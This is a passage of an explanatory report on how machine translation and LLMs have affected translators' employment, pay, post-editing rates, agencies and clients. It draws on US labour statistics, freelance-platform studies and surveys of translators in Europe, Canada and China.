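|---|---|---|---|
| Yilmaz and colleagues, Google | A major platform, 2016–2017 | Languages without the neural system | Fewer regular translations, no detectable change in transcreation |
| Qiao and colleagues | A global platform, May 2022 to October 2023 | Construction designers | Translators' jobs −9.0%, earnings −29.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | A leading platform, September 2021 to August 2023 | Less exposed submarkets | Fewer jobs and more bids per job in exposed submarkets |
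| Hui and colleagues | A large platform, before and after ChatGPT's release | Less affected occupations | Lower employment and earnings |
| Demirci and colleagues | A freelance platform, before and after ChatGPT's release | Jobs that rely on manual skills | Writing and coding posts −21% |

The percentages measure different things because Demirci and colleagues counted new job posts, while Qiao and colleagues followed translators who had already found work before the release. If newcomers took jobs from those established translators, the second measure would fall further but the first would not change.

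Qiao and colleagues could not count all the translation jobs on the platform they studied, because the category exceeded the platform's limits on data retrieval, but they could count jobs in two neighbouring fields. Relative to construction design, the total number of completed jobs fell by 24% in business writing and by 18% in language tutoring and interpreting.

New translation projects on the main freelance platforms fell by almost half over two years, according to the Online Labour Index. The figure has no comparison group, so it isn't an estimate of AI's effect.

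### Could something else explain the fall?

Construction designers may be a poor comparison group. Of the 13 fields that Qiao and colleagues compared with them, ten gained work after ChatGPT's release. Photographers gained most, with 24% more jobs, and it isn't obvious how a text chatbot would bring them that much work within a year. ChatGPT may have helped nearly all freelancers, but it seems at least as likely that construction designers had a bad year for other reasons, such as a weak building market.

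If so, that casts doubt on the result for web developers but not on the one for translators. The median of the 13 fields did about 9.5% better than construction design. Measured against that median field, translators' jobs fell by about 17% and web developers' jobs fell by about 3%. These figures are rough, because the researchers matched each field with a different set of designers. Using the median field would also bring the result for web developers closer to the other studies, which found falling demand for programming. Translators' jobs did worst of the 13 fields whichever field is used for comparison.

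Translators' losses would likewise look too small if the comparison group also lost work to AI. In the Google study, the comparison languages are more of a concern, because a client with a fixed budget who saves money on German translation might spend it on translation into a language without the new system. That would exaggerate the gap between the two groups of languages.

The pandemic moved a lot of work online, so part of any fall from 2022 to 2023 could be a return to normal. Comparing translators with other freelancers accounts for a slowdown across the whole platform, but not one specific to translation. Translators' work was not falling relative to designers' in the six months before ChatGPT's release, which is evidence against a translation-specific slowdown, but six months is a short period. Stronger evidence against the pandemic explanation is that translators also lost work in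 2016–2017, before the pandemic.

Some work may also have moved off the platforms. The more likely route is that clients switched to agencies that sell machine drafts that a person then edits. The platform's data would then show a lost job even though a person still did part of it, perhaps at a lower rate. Clients may also have hired translators directly to avoid the platform's fee, but they could do this long before ChatGPT, so it explains the results only if many more of them started in early 2023, and mainly in language work.

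Translators who lost income from translation did not necessarily lose as much income overall. Translation made up only 64.5% of the jobs that translators on the platform accepted, and Qiao and colleagues left the rest out of their estimates. Liu and colleagues found that freelancers more exposed to ChatGPT moved further into programming, where the average job paid $345, compared with $239 elsewhere. Those who moved earned more as a result. But they were disproportionately those who already had high ratings and earned a lot per bid, so many of the translators who most needed other work may not have been able to make the same move.

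### Platforms and the rest of the trade

The average translator in Qiao and colleagues' data accepted 0.43 translation jobs a month and earned $112 from them. Few people can live on that, so most were presumably students, part-timers, or professionals who got most of their work elsewhere. A 30% fall from $112 meant losing about $34 a month, and we can infer little from it about translators who work full-time for regular clients.

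Most large buyers don't use these platforms. Bureau Works, which sells translation software, criticized a different study, based on job advertisements, on similar grounds. Its spokesman argued that agencies already have networks of freelancers and are "not posting jobs online every time they need a translator." The company has an interest in denying that software replaces translators, but agencies do work this way. Clients who post one-off jobs online are also more likely to have short, simple texts that a free chatbot can translate well enough. The platform estimates therefore probably overstate the loss of work across the whole trade in the first year after ChatGPT.

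Barbara Leon, a freelance translator in Spain whom Lee interviewed in 2023, works at the other end of the market. She translates contracts, divorce agreements and immigration records between English and Spanish. She said ChatGPT translated the legal term "trust" as "confianza", the Spanish word for trusting someone. Later models may well get that word right, but some of her translations go to courts or government agencies that require an expert human translator to sign off the text.

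## Has machine translation reduced jobs for translators and linguists?

Machine translation seems to have slowed the growth of translators' employment in the United States, starting in about 2010. The number of translators and interpreters on employers' payrolls has since begun to fall. The main study of the slowdown estimates that there would have been about 28,000 more new jobs by 2023 without machine translation, though the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

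### Google Translate in 695 local labour markets

Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in translation*, studied what happened after Google released Translate as a phone app in 2010. Everyone in the United States could download the app at the same time, so there was no unaffected group of Americans to compare with. In the full paper, Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore compare 695 local labour markets to test whether employment grew more slowly where people took up Google Translate more.

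The researchers measured take-up of machine translation by local search interest in Google Translate. They combined these data with the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, job advertisements and wage data, according to Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), a short summary of the research. The summary reports that each 1% increase in use lowered growth in translators' employment by about 0.7 percentage points. Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) gives the coefficient as 0.71.

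Suppose two cities have 200 translators each, and employment would have grown by 10% in both. If use of Google Translate rises by 5% more in one of them, growth there is 3.5 points lower, leaving the city with 213 translators instead of 220. In practice the coefficient is hard to interpret, because a 1% rise in searches isn't the same as a 1% rise in the amount of text people translate.

Frey estimates that machine translation prevented the creation of about 28,000 translator jobs nationwide between 2010 and 2023, or roughly 2,150 a year. The Census Bureau's survey found 82,827 translators and interpreters in 2023, according to Data USA's *Interpreters and translators*. If Frey's estimate is right, there would have been about 111,000 without machine translation, so the occupation was about a quarter smaller as a result.

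The period covers statistical systems until about 2016, then neural ones, and only the first year of ChatGPT. The estimate therefore provides very little evidence about LLMs.

The effect on wages was less lasting. According to Mindplex, translators' wages dipped after 2007 but later recovered as translators moved to complex work that the software couldn't do. Part of the recovery may also have come from the worst-paid jobs disappearing, which would raise average pay even if nobody got a raise.

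### Growth that did not happen

The 28,000 figure could be correct even if few translators lost their jobs, because employment in the occupation was growing. The OECD reports that the United States employed around 20,000 interpreters and translators in 2001 and more than 50,000 in 2021. *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a Financial Times newsletter from June 2026, reports that this growth became very slow around 2010.

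If an agency with ten translators gets more work and buys software instead of hiring an eleventh, it dismisses nobody. The person it would have hired does something else and isn't counted as an unemployed translator. The ten who stay may still be worse off, because fewer employers are competing to hire them.

Some companies do dismiss translators. Michigan Public's *If AI is so good, why are there still so many jobs* (2024) recounts a prominent example from early 2024, when the language-learning app Duolingo cut translators who worked on its less popular courses. Dismissals attract more attention than jobs that are never advertised, but Frey estimates that unadvertised jobs accounted for far more of the losses before 2023.

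### Do the searches show cause?

Cities that took up Google Translate quickly differ from other cities in many ways, and some of these differences would hide job losses caused by the software. For example, recent migrants probably search for Google Translate a lot, and the hospitals and courts that serve them need interpreters, so a growing migrant population would raise both searches and employment. Other differences could make the software appear to reduce jobs when it doesn't. A city with many technology firms may adopt new software early and also lose translation jobs because those firms are quick to send the work to cheaper freelancers abroad.

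Frey and Llanos-Paredes addressed this problem with an instrumental variable, and the resulting estimates supported their main result. A valid instrument is hard to find here because the usual reasons for needing a translation app, such as migration, tourism and foreign trade, also create work for translators.

They also ran placebo tests, which repeat the analysis where the technology should have no effect. If searches for Google Translate were also linked to slower growth in plumbers' jobs, for example, something else about those cities would probably be holding back employment. The placebo tests also supported the result and, together with the instrument, make it fairly credible that machine translation reduced employment growth. They are much weaker evidence for the figure of 28,000.

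Gabriel Fairman, founder of the translation-software company wxrks, objects to the use of search data. He argues that the people who search for Google Translate are ordinary readers, whereas large companies buy most translation through vendors on long contracts. He is right that a search is not a business decision, but the method only requires that businesses use more machine translation in places where people search for it more. If searches track business use loosely but the errors are random, the estimated effect will usually be too small rather than too large.

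A bigger problem is that regular users don't need to search for machine translation. Someone with the app on her phone, or a browser that translates pages automatically, may use it every day without typing its name into Google. Searches could therefore level off in the places where people use it most.

Translators also don't have to live near their clients. If a publisher in New York replaces a translator in Ohio with software, the job disappears in Ohio, where local searches may not have changed. The comparison between cities misses that loss. It can also count jobs as lost when they have only moved within the country, for example when an agency moves its staff from a city with high use of machine translation to one with low use. Fairman suggests that some of the missing American jobs now exist in other countries. Those jobs would still be missing from the United States, but not necessarily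 because of machine translation.

These errors matter most for the national total, which extrapolates from differences between cities to a whole country where every city had Google Translate. The evidence fits a loss of tens of thousands of potential jobs better than a loss of a few hundred, but it isn't precise enough to reliably separate, for example, 15,000 from 40,000.

This study covers freelancers better than most employment statistics do, because the American Community Survey includes self-employed people. However, the survey records only a person's main job. A teacher who translates in the evenings counts as a teacher, and a freelancer who loses half her clients still counts as one translator. The study can therefore miss much of the fall in work that researchers have found on freelance platforms.

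### Demand for languages in other jobs

Far more people use a foreign language at work than translate for a living. Frey and Llanos-Paredes analysed millions of job advertisements and found weaker demand for foreign-language skills in areas that used machine translation more. This was true of all five languages they examined (Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German). As with translators' jobs, at least part of the weaker demand is slower growth. Coconote describes advertisements asking for Spanish, Chinese or German as growing significantly less in these areas.

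The effect was milder in IT and engineering. Coconote lists Chinese in these fields and in science as a modest exception to the general decline. Frey attributes this to the complex conversations that advanced technical jobs still involve, for which employers value a person who speaks the language. China's importance as a supplier of electronics may also have raised demand for Chinese speakers in these fields, regardless of translation software.

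Demand weakened for all five languages, which is somewhat surprising because Americans use them in different ways. In 2012, Google Translate could help an employee who read German technical manuals much more than a nurse who spoke Spanish with patients, because the app was a poor substitute for conversation. Employers might have wanted less written Spanish while still hiring Spanish speakers to talk with patients. Something other than translation software might also have reduced demand.

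Job advertisements also show what employers ask for, which is not always what they need. The OECD notes that employers in countries such as Sweden, where pupils have to learn English, may assume that applicants speak it and not mention it in an advertisement. American employers in cities with many bilingual people could do the same with Spanish. This would explain the result only if employers changed their habits more in the cities where searches grew more, which is possible but not obviously likely.

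The American findings may not apply to Europe, where employers mainly want English. In 2022, an average of 31% of online vacancies in the EU asked for English or were written in it. The averages for French, German and Spanish were 3% to 5%, excluding countries where nearly all advertisements are in that language. English was the sixth most requested skill in European online vacancies in 2021. Many jobs that require English involve meetings as well as documents, so software that translates text replaces only part of what employers want.

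### Steady vacancies in ten countries

Borgonovi, Hervé and Seitz (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Not lost in translation*, an OECD working paper. They counted online vacancies for professional translators and interpreters from 2015 to 2019 in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States, France, Germany, Italy and Sweden. Demand stayed roughly constant, and the OECD concluded that advances in machine translation had not replaced the work of language professionals in those years.

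Trends in vacancies differed between countries. *How AI Affected Translation and Language Professionals* (Marques, 2023), written for Lightcast, which supplied the data, reports that vacancies grew notably in the United States and Canada between 2018 and 2019. British vacancies fell considerably between 2016 and 2017 and then stabilised. Vacancies rose over the whole period in France, Germany and Italy but not in Sweden.

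The content of the jobs changed more than their number. In the English-speaking countries, the average advertisement listed 8 skills in 2015 and 12 in 2019. The share listing general skills, such as communication and working with others, rose from 47% to around 70%. By 2019, over 4.5% listed editing or post-editing. In the four EU countries, the share listing core AI skills rose from 1.4% to 3.6%. Employers seem to have wanted people who could work with the software, although advertisements may also have become longer because extra text online costs nothing.

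Both studies include the United States, so differences between countries can't explain why they reached such different conclusions. American vacancies even grew towards the end of the OECD's period, in the middle of the years for which Frey and Llanos-Paredes estimate a loss.

The period the OECD study covers explains some of the difference. It starts in 2015, when Google's app had been available for five years and growth in American translators' employment had already slowed, so we would expect it to find constant demand. The study also ends before the recent fall in employment, and only two or three years after Google adopted neural translation. A company with a three-year contract for human translation might not yet have reconsidered it.

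The difference in method probably explains more. Borgonovi and colleagues describe what happened, while Frey and Llanos-Paredes estimate what would have happened without machine translation. Constant vacancies are a large loss if world trade, migration and online business would have raised them by 20%, but no loss if nothing would have raised them. The vacancy data can't distinguish between these cases, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

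Vacancies are also a poor guide to the number of jobs. An employer that replaces every translator who retires will keep advertising even if its translation department never grows. More recruitment may also have moved online between 2015 and 2019, so a constant number of online vacancies could hide a fall in hiring. Work that agencies send to freelancers they already know doesn't appear in these data.

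Albanesi, Dias da Silva and colleagues (2024) found that in 16 European countries from 2011 to 2019, occupations more exposed to AI increased their share of employment on average. The gains were greatest in occupations with more young and skilled workers. However, the study used broad occupational groups, and the standard international classification puts translators in the same group as authors and journalists. The result shows that exposure to AI did not generally lead to job losses in Europe before 2020, but it does not show whether translators were an exception.

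### American employment figures up to 2026

The Financial Times reported that by 2026 translators and interpreters' share of US employment was almost 20% below its peak, and that their number had fallen markedly over the previous five years. Its data cover only employees, and it says freelancers have probably fared worse.

Official and semi-official sources give quite different totals, mainly because they count different people:

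| Source | People counted | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer survey, Bureau of Labor Statistics | Employees only | 56,920 (May 2020) | 52,060 (May 2025) | −8.5% |
| Employment projections, Bureau of Labor Statistics | Employees and self-employed | 68,200 (2016) | 73,900 (2025) | +8.4% |
| American Community Survey, Census Bureau | People whose main job is translating or interpreting | 82,827 (2023) | 82,682 (2024) | −0.2% |

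The first row comes closest to the newspaper's measure. It compares the Bureau of Labor Statistics count for 2020 with the 2025 count, as reproduced by the salary website Wagedex. The number of employees fell by 8.5%, much less than the 20% fall in their share of employment. If the peak came around 2020, more than half of the fall in share would be due to growth in other jobs. May 2020 is also an unusual starting point because the pandemic had just put millions of other Americans out of work, which temporarily raised the share of every occupation that kept its staff.

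Even the 8.5% is uncertain. The 2020 count has a standard error of 4.3%, so the true number could plausibly have been anywhere from about 52,000 to 62,000. The 2025 figure is at the bottom of that range and has its own margin of error. These two counts alone would not prove that employment fell, but the newspaper found a decline over several years, which makes a fall likely.

The latest figure in the third row comes from Data USA, and the change of 145 people is far smaller than the survey's margin of error. The number of people who mainly work as translators or interpreters therefore seems to have held steady in the second year after ChatGPT's release, but the work available to each of them could still have fallen sharply.

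### What forecasters expected

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has sharply lowered its forecasts of job growth for interpreters and translators. In 2016 it expected employment to grow by 17%, or 11,400 jobs, by 2026, according to a copy of the forecast on the careers website CareerPlanner, *Job Outlook for Interpreters and Translators*. By 2025 the occupation had added 5,700 jobs, half that number. The Bureau still expected growth of around 20% for 2021–2031, but Slator later reported that the Bureau had lowered a forecast of 3% to 2%, with about 7,500 openings a year.

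The latest forecast in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* is for employment to grow by 2%, or 1,500 jobs, from 2025 to 2035, compared with 3% for all occupations. The Bureau still expects about 6,000 openings a year, but nearly all of them would replace people who retire or change occupation. A student could therefore find a job even though the occupation has practically stopped growing, provided that employers continue to replace the people who leave.

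The Bureau says that AI is making translators more efficient but that many of their jobs "cannot be entirely automated". This may underestimate how many jobs employers can cut without fully automating any of them. If software lets three translators do the work of four, an employer with a fixed amount of work needs one fewer translator. The Financial Times also reports that more companies are starting to publish machine translations without paying anyone to check them.

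### Translators and interpreters share one statistic

All of these American figures combine translators, who work with written text, and interpreters, who work with speech or sign language. Between 2010 and 2023, Google Translate was mainly a threat to translators. A court could not use a phone app to interpret a witness's answers, and American Sign Language is a separate language that a text translator doesn't handle.

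The combined number of translators and interpreters can hide a large fall among translators. Take a hypothetical occupation with 40,000 translators and 40,000 interpreters. If the number of translators falls by a quarter and the number of interpreters rises by a quarter, the total stays the same even though 10,000 translator jobs have gone.

The Bureau's figures on employers give some idea of how many people may be interpreters. Schools and other educational services account for 15% of the jobs, hospitals for 7% and the rest of government for 5%. Many of these people presumably interpret for patients, parents and defendants. Another 28% are self-employed, and 30% work in professional, scientific and technical services, a category that includes translation agencies. The Bureau doesn't say how many people in each group translate and how many interpret.

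Its reasons for expecting growth also favour interpreters. It cites a more diverse population and the spread of video relay services, which let deaf people make phone calls through a sign language interpreter. Its discussion of AI refers to translators and localisation specialists, who adapt products for foreign markets. The number of translators could therefore fall even if the whole occupation grows by the forecast 2%.

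Counting translators and interpreters together also affects the estimate of 28,000 missing jobs. If hardly any of those were interpreters' jobs, the loss fell almost entirely on translators, a much smaller group, and their employment was more than a quarter below what it would have been. Coconote suggests that real-time speech translation may soon affect interpreters too, which would expose the jobs that have kept up the official total.

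## Who keeps the gain when translation gets cheaper?

Most of the gain seems to have gone to people who buy or read translations. Translators' rates for post-editing have often fallen by more than their speed has risen, and many agencies say clients are pushing their prices down too. Official US wage figures show a milder decline than translators report, but those figures leave out freelancers.

### How a saving is divided

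Suppose a client pays an agency €0.20 a word. The agency pays a freelance translator €0.10 a word, and she translates 300 words an hour, so she earns €30 an hour. Machine drafts make her 45% faster, the average increase in the 2024 experiment with thirteen LLMs. If her rate stayed the same, she would earn €43.50 an hour and keep the whole gain. If her rate fell to about €0.07 a word, she would still earn €30 an hour, and the agency or its client would keep the gain.

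Actual rates seem to have fallen further. In *Lost in compensation*, Girletti and Lefer (2025) surveyed 176 freelance translators in Belgium and 194 in Switzerland. Belgian agencies paid them about 40% less per word for post-editing than for translation, or €0.06 instead of €0.10. If the client's price also falls by 40%, as Lommel estimated in 2023, the client saves €0.08 a word.

The time the translator saves is worth only €0.031 a word at her old hourly pay, and this is the only gain to the economy. The rest of the client's saving is a transfer from the agency, whose margin shrinks by €0.04, and from the translator, whose hourly pay falls to €26.10. The client's starting price is invented, and a real agency may also cut its own costs, but the example suggests that a client can save more than the value of the translator's saved time.

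How much the translator keeps depends partly on her bargaining power. Many freelancers told Girletti and Lefer that agency rates are not negotiable. In Belgium 80% of post-editors did such work for agencies and only 16% for direct clients, while in Switzerland the shares were 34% and 60%. Swiss freelancers charged direct clients an average of 94 francs an hour for post-editing. Swiss agencies paid about 50 francs, though only six translators reported such a rate. (Part of the difference pays for the agency's work in finding clients and managing projects.)

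Fluent drafts also help people with less training offer post-editing, so agencies can more easily replace translators who refuse low rates. Agencies, in turn, have to pass the saving on to clients if new companies can rent the same software and undercut them. The news agency Xinhua (2026) reports in *更智能更专业 翻译行业迎“智变”* that China had 2,183 companies specialising in AI translation in 2025, 638 more than a year earlier.

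Clients also find it hard to judge quality. Someone who buys a Czech translation usually can't read Czech, so she sees the price but not the mistakes. If careful and careless work look the same to her, she has no reason to pay extra for the careful kind. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof described this problem in the market for used cars.

The unit of payment also affects who gains. A translator who charges by the word earns less per hour when the draft is bad and more when it is good. If she charges by the hour, the client pays for the extra time a bad draft takes but keeps the whole saving from a good one, unless she raises her rate. Most freelancers in both countries preferred hourly rates for post-editing. Belgian agencies mostly paid by the word, and in 81% of cases they also took a discount for text that resembled earlier translations.

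### Post-editing rates and the speed needed to break even

If a translator's rate falls to a fraction f of the old one, she has to produce 1/f times as much per hour to earn the same income.

Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles from English into Czech, told the Financial Times that one big agency used to offer $5.00 per minute of video. It cut the rate to $1.50 when it switched to post-editing machine translations, so he would have to complete 3.3 times as many minutes per hour to earn the same hourly income. Another translator, who works on legal, financial and academic texts, said agencies in her field had cut their rates per word by about half, so she would need to double her output to do the same.

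The table shows what would happen to hourly pay if each cut came with one of the speed gains that researchers have measured.

| Cut in rate | Output needed | Pay at +14% speed (GPT-4, Finland) | Pay at +45% (thirteen LLMs) | Pay at +66% (TranslateMedia) | Pay at +119% (English to Dutch, *DivEMT*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (Belgian agencies) | 1.7 times | −32% | −13% | 0% | +31% |
| 50% (per word) | 2 times | −43% | −28% | −17% | +10% |
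| 70% (subtitles) | 3.3 times | −66% | −57% | −50% | −34% |

A translator whose rate is cut by 40% can still earn more per hour if she works in a language pair with large speed gains. With a 70% cut, she would need to be 233% faster to earn the same per hour, and the highest average gain for any language pair in these studies was 130%. The last row is the least certain because none of the studies timed subtitlers, who also have to fit the text to the screen and the dialogue.

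The two larger cuts come from individual translators and may be extreme. The Belgian figure is an average, but 90 freelancers gave an agency rate for translation and only 40 gave one for post-editing, and the two groups may differ. By the median rates, the cut was 44%, and a translator would have to edit 1.8 times as many words per hour to break even. But a translator who edits 1.7 times as many words per hour earns her old income only if agencies send her 1.7 times as many words.

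The rates Belgian agencies pay for ordinary translation have hardly changed since a 2018 survey by the national translators' association, so inflation has eroded them. Translators' pay from agencies therefore seems to have fallen mainly because post-editing replaced translation, and less because agencies cut their translation rates. Direct clients' average rate fell from €0.13 to €0.12 a word over the same period.

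### American wages

The Financial Times reports that US translators' pay relative to the whole-economy average peaked around 2010, and that typical translators' wages are now consistently below that average for the first time. Translators do better when medians are compared. The median translator or interpreter earned 25% more than the median worker in May 2016, according to official figures reported by Slator. The gap was 7% in May 2021, according to Slator's *Translation and Interpreting Wages in the United States*, but Slator puts it at about 20% for 2024.

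Both accounts can be correct. Very high earners pull the average wage well above the median, so the typical translator can earn more than most workers but less than the average wage. The newspaper's series is the better evidence of a long decline because it starts before Google Translate became widely used, but the medians make it doubtful that the decline has been steady.

Pym and Torres-Simón (2021), in *Is automation changing the translation profession?*, found a structural spread in translators' pay. They saw some signs that the spread might widen in certain parts of the market, because large companies were adopting automated workflows faster than small firms and freelancers.

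The spread of wages among employees has narrowed. The table compares the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* with the 2025 figures in O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 27-3091.00*.

| Annual pay of US interpreters and translators | May 2011 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-paid tenth earn at most | $23,710 | $37,070 | +56% |
| Median | $44,160 | $60,170 | +36% |
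| Highest-paid tenth earn at least | $88,010 | $103,660 | +18% |
| Ratio of highest to lowest | 3.7 | 2.8 | |

Pay at the top rose 18% over fourteen years, which is a substantial cut after inflation. This would fit the idea that AI reduces the value of expertise, but there are other explanations. Low pay rose quickly across the American economy after the pandemic, and the worst-paid translation jobs may have disappeared. The figures also combine translators with interpreters and exclude the self-employed, so they can't show whether the gap between freelancers who work for agencies and well-connected specialists has grown.

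### What translators report

Associations and universities have often surveyed translators in recent years. ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025) is part of the largest regular series. In Britain, the *Translators work related quality of life survey report 2025* (2025) covers members of the Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI), and ITI (2026) summarises its results. Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) surveyed the members of Quebec's professional association for *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*. Girletti and Lefer give the figures for the three Europe-wide surveys in the table.

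| Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| European Language Industry Survey, 2024 | 919 freelancers in 49 countries | First overall decline in both activity and prices |
| European Language Industry Survey, 2025 | 654 freelancers in 42 countries | 57% earn enough from freelancing, 23% consider leaving |
| European Language Council, 2024 | 600, mostly freelancers | Rates stable or higher for about 70% |
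| Girletti and Lefer, Belgium | 133 on this question | 38% satisfied with their income, 49% dissatisfied |
| Girletti and Lefer, Switzerland | 153 on this question | 60% satisfied with their income, 27% dissatisfied |
| ITI, Britain | 381 members | A quarter feel fairly paid for their experience |
| Bowker and Rodrigues, Quebec | 197 on this question | 29% think of leaving because of AI |

All of these surveys were voluntary. In Quebec, 175 of the roughly 2,750 people invited completed the questionnaire, or 6%. Translators who have lost work may be keener to answer, which would make the results too pessimistic, but those who have already left the profession mostly don't answer, which would make them too optimistic. Girletti and Lefer suspect that the European survey missed people who had left, because the number of freelancers who took part fell by 29% in a year.

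In one of the two European surveys from 2024, most freelancers reported falling prices, while in the other about 70% reported stable or rising rates. That gap is too large to be chance in samples of this size, so the surveys must have reached different people or asked different questions. They are useful for learning what translators complain about (low rates come first almost everywhere), but not for estimating how far the average translator's income has fallen.

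Translators can be unhappy with their pay and still like their work. In Belgium, 64% of respondents were satisfied with their jobs overall, and the British respondents scored higher than UK academics on most aspects of working life.

### Does post-editing drive out experts?

The Financial Times argues that AI is de-skilling translation. The machine does the interesting part of the job, working out how to express a meaning in another language, and a person checks the result. Checking it properly is tiring because the translator has to read the original and the draft side by side. Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English, called it "two or three times harder than pure translation work". The rate is also lower, so the translator has to hurry. Experienced translators then refuse the work, and less skilled people take it.

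The evidence for lower rates is good. If the claim that post-editing is harder means that it takes longer, it conflicts with the timing studies, in which most translators finish sooner with a draft. But an hour of checking could be more exhausting than an hour of translating. Chechelnitsky, Gururaja and colleagues interviewed 19 translators for *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026), and seven described reading through a text before starting, to learn its terms and tone. A translator who has to double her speed will be tempted to skip this.

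Experienced translators in the British survey were less engaged with post-editing than others, as one would expect from the argument. Bowker and Rodrigues add that respondents who did more post-editing felt less fairly paid. Yet these respondents were also more engaged with it, perhaps because people who like the work accept more of it.

The evidence for the last step, in which less skilled people replace the experts, comes mainly from interviews. In a 2022 survey by the French translators' society, 57% of respondents said they refused post-editing, but surveys like this don't show who did the work instead. Beginners also seem to be doing worse than experts. Among European freelancers with less than two years' experience, the share who saw translation as a viable long-term career fell from 69% to 41% between 2024 and 2025. Xinhua reports that AI has clearly replaced junior posts in China,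 while senior translators have become scarcer.

Expertise could still decline, though more slowly, if too few beginners get the chance to become experts. Of the 48 Quebec translators who felt able to supervise a student placement, 23 had become less willing or unwilling to do so because of AI. These numbers are small, but placements are part of the training that Quebec requires for certification.

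### Moving to specialised, certified or creative work

A common reply is that translators can move to work that machines do badly or that clients won't trust to a machine. Specialising was among the most common strategies in the Quebec survey, although more respondents called themselves generalists than named any single specialism. Certification rules still protect some legal and official work. Fan (2026) reports in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* that Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing, said no reputable publisher would print unedited machine output, though his position gives him some interest in saying so.

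Creative work looks less safe, since demand for it on freelance platforms also fell after ChatGPT's release. In January 2026 the French division of the romance publisher Harlequin replaced many of its in-house translators with AI and freelance post-editors, according to Publishers Weekly's *PEN America Finds Literary Translators Underpaid, Underappreciated* (2026). Bowker and Rodrigues describe entertainment as a growing field in Europe and suggest that Quebec's translators look into it. However, Čermoch works in that field as a subtitler, and his rate fell by 70%.

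*Working Conditions of Audiovisual Translators in Europe* (2026) finds only a limited correlation between translators' experience and their income. It also suggests that they may benefit from organising collectively, which makes sense if weak bargaining power is part of the reason for poor pay.

The reply is most convincing for people who already have a specialism and direct clients. It is weaker as advice to a whole profession, since niches pay well partly because few people work in them. If thousands of generalists retrained as patent translators, rates for patent translation would probably fall too.

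### Agencies and industry revenue

Agencies have not simply kept the money that translators lost. Half of the language companies in the 2025 European survey said AI had hurt their business, because clients sent them less work or pushed down the price of post-editing. That fits Slator's estimate that traditional agencies' revenue shrank in 2025.

Some translation companies are still growing. TransPerfect, one of the largest, raised its revenue by 7% to $1.32 billion in 2025, according to Slator's *TransPerfect Posts 7% Growth in 2025 as Language Services Fall Below 50%*. But the company also runs call centres and legal services, and traditional language services made up less than half of its revenue for the first time. Nimdzi reports that most providers expect higher revenue in 2026. Revenue is weak evidence of who keeps the gain, though, because an agency can sell more while earning less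 on each job.

In China, clients were already pushing for lower rates in 2024, yet over 80% of translation firms maintained or increased their operating income that year, Wang (2025) reported in *From ink pens to AI, Chinese translators embrace tech surge*. The industry's output then fell about 1%, from 70.8 billion yuan in 2024, according to the agency TalkingChina (2025), to 70.12 billion in 2025, according to Xinhua.

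Peng warned against reading too much into the output figure, because it omits technology companies' translation revenue. If a client switches from an agency to a technology company's AI service, recorded output falls even though the client still pays for translation. Lower prices could also reduce recorded output while the amount of translated text grows. Nearly 30% of Chinese translation jobs now involve no human translator, and about 40% are post-editing.

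The total also depends heavily on how the industry is defined, so a 1% change in it is weak evidence of anything. Beijing Review (2026) cites a report that puts China's language services at more than 248 billion yuan in 2024, over three times the translators' association's total, with a workforce of 2.07 million. The association counts 6.87 million people, which works out at roughly 10,000 yuan a year each, so most of them must work part-time or for employers whose output it doesn't count.

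### Buyers' savings and free translation

Few buyers of translation publish what they save, but China Literature, an online publisher, is an exception. It cut its translation costs by over 90% with AI. It translated more novels in 2024 than in all previous years combined, according to MultiLingual's *AI Translation Is Driving Chinese Literature Beyond Borders*, while some of its human translators' incomes fell by up to half. If the 90% refers to the cost per novel, the publisher can now translate ten books for the old price of one. Its readers also gain if the translations are good enough, though some have complained of odd phrasing.

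Bowker and Rodrigues report that the Canadian government's Translation Bureau, the country's main employer of translators, has also announced job cuts, and will lose a quarter of its staff by 2030. The Bureau's accounts will show a lower wage bill, but they won't include any time that civil servants elsewhere spend correcting machine drafts, which would reduce the saving to taxpayers.

People who use free translation tools keep nearly all of their gain, and no price measures it. If users value a machine-translated word at a tenth of a cent on average, a hundredth of the human price assumed earlier, the trillion words Google translates each month are worth $12 billion a year to them, or about a dollar a month each. That total is more than eight times the estimated sales of machine translation in 2025. The tenth of a cent is a guess, and the true value could easily be several times higher or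 lower.

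## What do workers in other fields gain from translation tools?

Free translation can also help workers in other fields do their jobs better. A stock analyst who follows an American company with factories in Germany could learn from German newspapers and competitors' reports, but she would rarely pay to have them translated. Fang and Lin (2023), in *Breaking the Language Barriers?*, cite a price of $180 to $250 per 1,000 words in the United States in 2020, and a wait of a few hours to a few days. A 10,000-word report would cost around $2,000, and the typical analyst in their data follows 16 companies. Banks employ a few translators, but one translator told the researchers that they mainly work on investment products and confidential documents.

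Google Translate gives an analyst a rough translation of a report immediately and for free. Fang and Lin estimate that analysts' forecasts became more accurate as a result. American inventors cited patents more often when Google had translated them from Chinese. Scientists who write in a second language publish much more after they start to use LLMs, though it's less clear how much of the increase the LLMs caused, or how much science gains from it.

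### Forecasts for multinational companies

The quality of a financial analyst's work is easier to measure than that of most office work. An analyst forecasts a company's annual earnings per share, and the error is the difference between that forecast and the figure the company later reports.

Google Translate started in April 2006 with nine foreign languages and had 108 by June 2020. Fang and Lin of Singapore Management University used this gradual rollout as a natural experiment. Google added Polish in 2008 and Turkish in 2009, for example, so the tool could help analysts of a company with Polish subsidiaries a year before it could help analysts of one with Turkish subsidiaries. They found that Google's timing depended largely on the language itself and its number of speakers, and found no significant link to the number of American subsidiaries in the countries concerned.

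The study counted a company as affected once at least 10% of its subsidiaries were in countries whose main language Google Translate covered. It used difference-in-differences on 5,520 American companies from 1998 to 2020, of which 40% became affected at some point, and controlled for factors such as size, debt and profitability.

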